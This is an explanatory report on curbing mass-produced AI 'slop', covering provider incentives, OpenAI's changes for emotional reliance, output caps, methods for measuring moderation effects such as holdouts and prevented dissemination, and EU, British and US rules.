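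A provider can also earn money from checking text for slop. At the prices in the study by Desai and colleagues, checking a text with an OpenAI model costs about 2.7 cents. If another OpenAI model wrote the text, the company gets paid for both the writing and the checking. A free, reliable detector would compete with something OpenAI sells, so this incentive matters even if OpenAI doesn't want more slop.

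Comparing how often a company demotes videos from its own generator and from its rivals' could reveal favoritism. Suppose Meta demoted 20% of videos from other generators but only 5% of those from its own, Vibes, although viewers rated both groups equally. That would be good evidence that the rule was protecting Meta's product. Meta could publish these figures without revealing how its ranking works.

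### Changing how the model responds

OpenAI's work on emotional reliance is the best-documented case of a provider changing a model because of a harmful pattern of use that its policies allow. People who talk to ChatGPT every evening break no rule, and each conversation may be harmless on its own. The concern is that some people become attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations.

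OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users (150,000 per 100 million) and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment. Small detection errors can distort estimates of something this rare, a problem OpenAI compares to testing for a rare disease. If the detector wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.15%.

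OpenAI first wrote a detailed guide that distinguished healthy use from worrying use and described good and bad responses to each. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped write ideal responses and rate the model's answers for the wider project, which also covered psychosis and suicide. OpenAI then trained the model on this material. In its example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The new model thanks them, explains that it wants to add to what people give them rather than replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

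| Measure for emotional reliance | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in real traffic that fell short of the guide | GPT-5 from August 2025 | About 80% fewer |
| Undesired answers to hard conversations, judged by clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% fewer |
| Compliant answers on an automated test of hard conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | 97%, up from 50% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives more exact scores for the automated test, on which the failure rate fell by about 95%, from 49.3% to 2.4%. The improvement in real traffic was smaller, so the test alone would have made the change look more effective than it was. The clinicians found a still smaller improvement, but their comparison used an older model. They also disagreed fairly often, reaching the same verdict on 71% to 77% of responses across the three subjects.

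All three measures concern what the model wrote, so they don't show whether users became less attached, saw more of their friends or moved to a companion app that did more to keep them talking. OpenAI would need to follow users over several months to find out.

OpenAI made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for later models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported a forecast for the wider category of disallowed mental health responses. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used an automated grader to count the disallowed ones. The predicted rate was roughly 40% lower, down from about 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI tested many categories at a lenient significance threshold without correcting for the number of comparisons, so any single apparent change could easily be due to chance. The result suggests that mental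 health responses had at least not worsened, but it doesn't measure emotional reliance separately.

Content floods are harder to address through product design than emotional reliance, which develops within conversations the provider can study and puts the user at risk. If someone requests 3,000 podcast scripts, each in a new conversation, the model writing one script has no information about the others. The people who will have to search past the episodes are not part of those conversations and can't object.

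Documents that set out how a model should behave could tell it to consider third parties who might be harmed. OpenAI's Model Spec now explicitly states that the model should support users' real-world relationships, but that protects the user. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models deals more directly with harm to third parties. It asks Claude to weigh how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it affects, and how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available. It also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them.

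Suppose 1,000 people ask for help writing a vulnerability report for curl. Almost all of them mean well, so a model that looks only for bad intentions will help them send 300-line reports. A model that considers the combined effect on the maintainers should probably still help, but with a short summary and a program that reproduces the flaw, as Stenberg asks. By the same reasoning, the model has little reason to refuse to write a script for a pollen podcast, because each script does almost no harm and the user could easily get it elsewhere.

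### A farm that wants 1,000 images a day

That last point is the main objection to nearly everything a single provider can do. Suppose an image farm makes 1,000 pictures a day and its provider caps each account at 100 a day. The farm can keep up its output by using ten accounts or by downloading an open-weight model, which has no cap. The table assumes that a subscription costs $20 a month and that a rented processor costs 50 cents an hour and takes ten seconds per image.

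| How the farm gets its images | Cost per month | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| One subscription without the cap | $20 | 0.07 cents |
| Ten subscriptions with the cap | $200 | 0.67 cents |
| Open-weight model on a rented processor | $42 | 0.14 cents |

The cap will only about double the farm's costs, because the farm will switch to the open model rather than pay ten times as much. If each image earns half a cent, the farm stays in business. In general, a provider can't raise a producer's costs above those of the cheapest alternative, however strict its limit. Free accounts would weaken the cap further, since the farm could open ten of them and pay nothing.

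A cap that drives the largest producers to open models could also leave everyone else worse off, by making their output harder to find without reducing it. Pictures a farm makes with a provider's model may carry a hidden watermark and a record of their origin, and the provider can link the accounts that made them. An open model may add no watermark, and nobody monitors what a farm does on a rented processor.

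The closure of Sora, one of the best-known video apps, was an extreme version of such a cap. A few weeks later, slop still made up more than half of the TikTok feed that Kapwing tested. Kapwing had no matching count from before the closure, and developers could still use the Sora model at the time, so this doesn't measure how much production moved elsewhere.

Limits work better on casual users than on content farms. Someone who makes 150 images a day for fun is unlikely to spend a weekend installing a model to get the last 50. Suppose a provider has 1,000 such users and 20 farms that each make 1,000 images a day, for a total of 170,000. If a cap holds the casual users to 100 each and the farms make just as many images with other tools, total output falls by 29%, to 120,000. With 100 casual users and 100 farms, it falls by only 4%. A provider therefore needs to know who makes most of the content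 to predict a cap's effect.

Measures that cover many providers are harder to escape. A shared detection service would still recognize the farm's images after the farm moved from one member to another, and a legal duty to mark output, like the European Union's, removes the advantage of choosing a provider that doesn't mark it. Providers probably couldn't agree on prices or output caps without risking a breach of competition law, so common limits of that kind would need legislation. None of these measures affects a model that someone has already downloaded. For images made with such a model, the platform has to rely on its own detection and conduct rules.

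Providers don't need a shared scheme for changing how their models respond when the user has the same aim as the people affected. Most of the contributors in Raskin and colleagues' sample of slop pull requests had sent only one. If a model suggests adding a test first, someone who wants a project to accept their code has no reason to look for another model.

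## Testing results, giving reasons and hearing appeals

A chatbot's advice to add a test may save reviewers time, or contributors may ignore it. The provider could find out by giving the advice to a random half of the people who ask for help with a code change, then checking how projects respond to each half's work. Someone who loses an audience or an income because of a measure may want to know the reason and dispute it, even if the measure works well on average.

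### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

Companies often report how many items they removed, but this number can rise while the problem gets worse. If uploads of slop grow from 1,000 to 3,000 a day and removals double from 500 to 1,000, the amount that stays online quadruples. Prevalence is a better measure of outcomes because it counts how often people view the content.

Prevalence can also change for reasons unrelated to the measure, such as the release of a new video generator, so a platform needs a comparison group. The most reliable one is usually a randomized holdout. For example, the platform could demote slop for 95% of viewers and leave a random 5% with the old feed. Both groups are exposed to the same news and new AI tools, so any clear difference should come from the demotion.

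A holdout can still give a misleading result, because operators react to demotion in the other 95% of feeds. Suppose slop made up 15% of views before the change, and operators respond by doubling their uploads. Slop might then make up 8% of views for most people and 20% in the holdout. Comparing the two groups would show a 12-point fall, but for most viewers slop has fallen only seven points.

Penalizing a random half of the operators has a similar problem, because the other half can pick up the lost views. Suppose each half started with 10% of all views, and the penalized half ended with 3% and the other half with 15%. Comparing the two halves would suggest that the penalty cut views by 80%, although total prevalence fell only from 20% to 18%.

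A staggered rollout avoids much of this. The platform introduces the measure in one country after another, in random order, and compares the countries that have it with those that don't yet. Operators in each country face the full penalty, so the result includes their reaction. The method works less well for wordless cat videos, because one operator can aim them at every country at once.

If a measure starts everywhere on the same day, researchers can use an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened. For example, if prevalence had been rising by one percentage point a month and then stayed at 16% for the six months after the measure began, a before-and-after comparison would show no effect. But the earlier trend would have taken prevalence to 22%, so the estimated effect is a reduction of six points. Anything else that happened around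 the same date can distort the estimate. A comparative version reduces this risk by also tracking similar content that the measure didn't target.

Outsiders can seldom run randomized experiments on a platform. *Content Moderation in Online Platforms* (Horta Ribeiro, 2024), a doctoral thesis of six studies, uses one large field experiment and otherwise relies on observational data.

### Prevented dissemination

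A removal or demotion does little good if most of the audience has already seen the item. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, propose measuring "prevented dissemination", which compares a post's predicted spread with its spread before the platform acted. As a share, it is

prevented dissemination = 1 − (spread before action ÷ predicted spread without action)

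The researchers applied the measure to 2.6 million Facebook posts from news and entertainment pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They had no view counts, so they used likes, shares and comments. Removing posts prevented only 24–30% of the engagement they would otherwise have received. A typical post got half of its engagement within three hours, and posts got 83.5% of theirs within two days, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). Edelson said most of the removed posts were "a variety of spam", so the finding is especially relevant to slop.

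Suppose a platform has 10 unwanted posts that would each get 100,000 views and 1,000 that would each get 500. If views build up as fast as engagement did on Facebook, acting quickly on the 10 large posts prevents far more views than acting slowly on the 1,000 small ones.

| Action | Posts removed | Views prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 10 large posts after three hours | 10 | 500,000 |
| Remove the 1,000 small posts after two days | 1,000 | 82,500 |
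| Remove all 1,010 posts after two days | 1,010 | 247,500 |

A company that reported only removals would make the first option look like the worst.

Something similar happened on Facebook after the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, studied posts from 2,551 US news sources. Removals rose from 183 a day in the weeks before the attack to 575 a day in mid-January. But many of the later removals were of older posts, and the share of engagement prevented fell from 21% to 15%. Removals more than 30 hours after posting prevented just 0.6% of engagement.

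In the earlier period, 61 viral posts accounted for about 45% of the engagement with all 3,843 removed posts. Facebook took slightly longer to remove these posts than the others, although speed mattered most for them.

Neither study measures all of Facebook's moderation. The researchers could not see posts that Facebook blocked before publication, or tell why a post disappeared or whether its owner had deleted it. Goldstein and colleagues checked each post only once a day, so they may have missed some of the fastest removals.

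A platform can increase prevented dissemination by acting sooner or by slowing the spread of posts it hasn't checked. Goldstein and colleagues recommend investigating the second approach. The delay would be a problem for urgent news, but not for something like a cat video. A platform could limit a new bulk uploader to 1,000 recommended views per video until someone has looked at the channel.

The measure's one serious gap is that it leaves out what the feed shows in place of a removed video. If a similar slop video replaces it, prevented dissemination goes up while viewers see as much slop as before. The measure helps a platform decide which items to review first, but the platform still needs prevalence to judge the result.

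### Facebook's vaccine policy

In late 2020, Facebook began removing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and the accounts that repeatedly posted them. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, tested the policy with a comparative interrupted time series. They identified 206 antivaccine pages and groups and 110 provaccine ones, projected a year of earlier trends forward, and compared the projections with actual activity up to February 2022.

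Facebook's policy succeeded by the usual measures of removals and post counts, but engagement did not show the same success. Facebook removed 65 of the antivaccine pages and groups, nearly a third. Posts on antivaccine pages fell to 49% of the projected level, and posts in antivaccine groups fell to 32%.

| Antivaccine venues | Posts, compared with projection | Engagement, compared with projection | 95% confidence interval for engagement |
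|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 51% lower | 27% lower | 72% lower to 90% higher |
| Groups | 68% lower | 33% higher | 5% to 69% higher |

The groups had a third as many posts as expected from the earlier trend but a third more engagement, so each post drew about four times the expected engagement. Some kinds of claim that seemed to break Facebook's rules, such as allegations of severe vaccine reactions, also made up a larger share of the content remaining on the pages.

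One of the researchers, Lorien Abroms, said people were "equally likely to engage with vaccine misinformation" before and after the removals (quoted in CIDRAP's *Facebook's policy on anti-COVID vaccine content didn't stop users from finding it*). The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the interval for pages is so wide that engagement there could have fallen by more than half. COVID-19 vaccines also became available just as the policy began, so interest would probably have surged anyway, and engagement might have been even higher without the policy. The provaccine comparison should account for some of this, but it included only eight groups, and the rise in antivaccine groups was not significantly larger than the rise in those eight.

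The study shows that a large fall in posts doesn't guarantee a fall in engagement. Broniatowski and colleagues attribute this to Facebook's design, which gave people several routes to the same material. Pages linked to one another, groups posted the same links within seconds, and the feed promoted posts that drew reactions. A simulation matched the later data best when the researchers assumed people moved to the remaining pages and groups instead of losing interest. Links to less moderated sites such as Rumble and Gab also became about three times as common.

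Shutting down a platform can displace its users to similar ones. Horta Ribeiro compared users of Parler, a lightly moderated social network, with users of other fringe networks before and after Parler went offline in January 2021. Parler's users became more likely to visit the other networks, and their overall use of fringe networks did not fall significantly.

People probably don't search as hard for a missing slop channel, so the greater concern is that other slop will replace it in the feed. A platform that removes a hundred channels should therefore measure slop across the whole feed, including from channels it has never acted against.

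### YouTube's reversal on election denial

Platforms also need to know what happens when they lift a rule. On June 2, 2023, YouTube stopped removing false claims that widespread fraud had affected the 2020 US presidential election, ending a ban in place since January 2021. Many commentators expected a large increase in such videos. Pisharody, Norton and colleagues looked for one on YouTube, Facebook, Google and the messaging service Telegram in *Changes in YouTube’s Content Moderation Policy Had Little Detectable Impact*.

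For daily counts, the researchers used a regression discontinuity, which fits one trend to the days just before a change and another to the days just after, then measures any jump between them. They examined 11 outcomes, including the number of videos matching election-denial keywords, the number of channels posting them, and searches for the same terms. Ten showed no statistically significant change over one to three months. The share of discussion about election conspiracies in far-right Telegram groups fell, but it had begun falling before June 2.

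A finding of "no detectable change" does not rule out a fairly large change in some cases. The estimate for searches on YouTube was a 25% rise, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 155% rise. The researchers counted videos and channels but not views, so people could have watched more election denial without the count changing. They also stopped collecting videos at the fifth page of search results, which could hide an increase if many searches reached that limit.

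Even a firm result would not show that the ban had been pointless. Pisharody and colleagues suggest that many creators had spent more than two years building audiences elsewhere and saw little reason to return. YouTube had not restored their old accounts or videos, and it still banned false claims about upcoming elections. The researchers call staying away "continued substitution", as opposed to "return". Creators displaced by a rule can therefore stay away after it is lifted, at least for a few months and between elections.

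Slop producers would probably return much faster. The owner of a channel with no loyal audience loses nothing by coming back, and can upload a thousand videos on the first afternoon if YouTube pays for them again. A platform that wants to relax a rule on bulk content should test the change in a few countries first, and decide beforehand how large a rise in the prevalence of slop would make it stop.

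### European duties on lawful content

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to examine the risks their services create, though it doesn't ban slop. Article 34, which Prighter's *Risk assessment* (2025) reproduces, requires an assessment every year and before the launch of any new function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children, well-being and media pluralism. Companies must also consider "inauthentic use or automated exploitation" of their services.

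Synthetic war reports and a flood of AI videos aimed at toddlers could fall under these headings, though dull history videos seem less likely to. If a company finds a systemic risk, Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against that risk. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that the law suggests measures without prescribing any one of them, so a company can choose between labels and demotion, for example.

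"Effective" should mean that companies publish the kind of evidence described above, but so far they have published little. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress in the November 2025 reports on risks to civic discourse and elections. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticizes the EU's first report on systemic risks for mainly summarizing what was already public and not identifying good practices. Later editions of the EU report should include more as data on effectiveness become available (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*).

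The rules on individual decisions are more concrete. Article 17, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires hosting services of every size to explain a removal, demotion or loss of payment to the person affected. The explanation must state the facts, the rule applied, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. This should end the silent demotion of posts that break a rule.

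The duty to give reasons doesn't apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so a platform owes no explanation to an ordinary spam network. A company that openly mass-produces AI podcasts isn't obviously deceptive, so it would probably still be owed one. The duty also covers only restrictions imposed because content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. Snap's published rule on wholly AI-generated videos probably counts as such a term. But a platform that ranks videos lower for being dull could argue that it found no breach and so owes no reasons.

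Under Article 20 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), online platforms other than small companies must also give people at least six months to complain, free of charge. They can't leave the decision on a complaint to software alone. Users can then go to a certified outside body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. Appeals Centre Europe's *Content Removals on Facebook* describes one such body, which hears disputes about Facebook, TikTok and YouTube.

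### Britain and the United States

Britain planned broader duties in its Online Safety Bill, which would have made the largest services assess lawful content that was harmful to adults and state how they would treat it. The government removed those duties in November 2022, after critics argued that they would push companies to delete lawful speech. The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, instead provides for the largest services to apply their own terms consistently and give adults tools to avoid certain content, such as material that promotes self-harm. The Act also keeps duties to protect children from some lawful content. It does not list AI slop as a category under either the adult tools or the child protection duties.

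In the United States, the First Amendment limits how government can regulate lawful speech but leaves companies free to set stricter rules. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court majority said that platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. The Court left open how this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts and over good-faith decisions to restrict them. Brookings' *Dual use regulation* describes companies' work against terrorist and hate groups, which relies on that protection and often goes much further than the government could.

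A US platform can demote slop without proving it is harmful, and no federal law gives the owner of a demoted channel a general right to reasons or an appeal. A law ordering platforms to demote lawful slop would probably face a serious constitutional challenge.

### Which rules reach AI providers

Most of these duties apply only to services that host or spread content. The European law defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and "disseminates information to the public" (EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*). Meta's Vibes feed fits that definition, but a company that only returns a finished script to the customer who requested it does not.

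ChatGPT is a partial exception. On August 31, 2026, the EU designated it a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess too. Approved researchers will be able to request data about those risks. It is not yet clear whether the new duties or the data access will cover podcast scripts that people write in ChatGPT and publish elsewhere.

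| Rule | Does it reach an AI provider that hosts no public content? |
|---|---|
| EU risk assessment and mitigation (Articles 34–35) | Only if the EU designates its service, as with ChatGPT |
| EU duty to give reasons (Article 17) | Not if it hosts nothing; unclear for chatbots that store conversations |
| EU complaints system (Article 20) | No |
| British duties on lawful content | Mostly no, unless the service also offers search or lets users share content |
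| US protection of editorial choices | A provider can refuse requests under its contract, but it is less clear that Section 230 covers what its own model writes |

The AI Act's marking duty applies to providers, but it gives no right to reasons or an appeal. A podcast company could therefore have fewer rights when a provider closes its account than when a platform demotes one episode, although losing the account may harm it much more.

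### Reasons and appeals for bulk content

Even where the law requires an explanation, a vague one doesn't help the person who receives it. If a platform tells the history channel's owner only that the videos are "low quality", the owner can't tell what to dispute or correct. The platform could instead say that 40 of last week's 350 videos used the same script with different kings, and link to three of them. The owner could then show that the scripts differ, or fix them.

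Appeals can also overload reviewers. A company that publishes 3,000 episodes a week could use AI to appeal the demotion of each one. The platform can avoid most of this work by making one decision about the operator, based on a sample of episodes, and hearing one appeal against it. That appeal deserves careful review, because the operator's whole income may depend on it.

The checklist below lists what an outsider would need to judge a measure. It includes error rates from a random sample of decisions because overturn rates exclude mistakes that nobody appeals.

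| What an outsider needs to know | What a platform should publish | What an AI provider should publish |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | Its wording, start date and examples on both sides of the line | The same, including examples of what counts as spam |
| Whether the harm fell | Prevalence from random samples of views that people have reviewed, using the same narrow and broad definitions each time | Output of the heaviest accounts before and after, since the provider has no view counts |
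| What the comparison was | The holdout, rollout order or projected trend, with margins of error | Results for similar accounts that, at random, did not get the warning or limit |
| How quickly the company acted | Prevented dissemination, with separate figures for the most viewed items | Number of items an account made before the first warning |
| Where the activity went | Views of similar content that filled the gap, and each operator's total across channels | Share of restricted customers who opened new accounts |
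| Who was affected by mistake | Error rates from a random sample of decisions, with separate figures for newcomers | The same, with separate figures for legitimate bulk users |
| How people could respond | Removals, demotions and payment losses counted separately, with appeals, outcomes and waiting times | Warnings, limits and bans counted by reason, with the same details on appeals |
| Whether anyone can check the figures | Sampled posts and view counts for independent researchers | Grouped data on bulk use, without private conversations |
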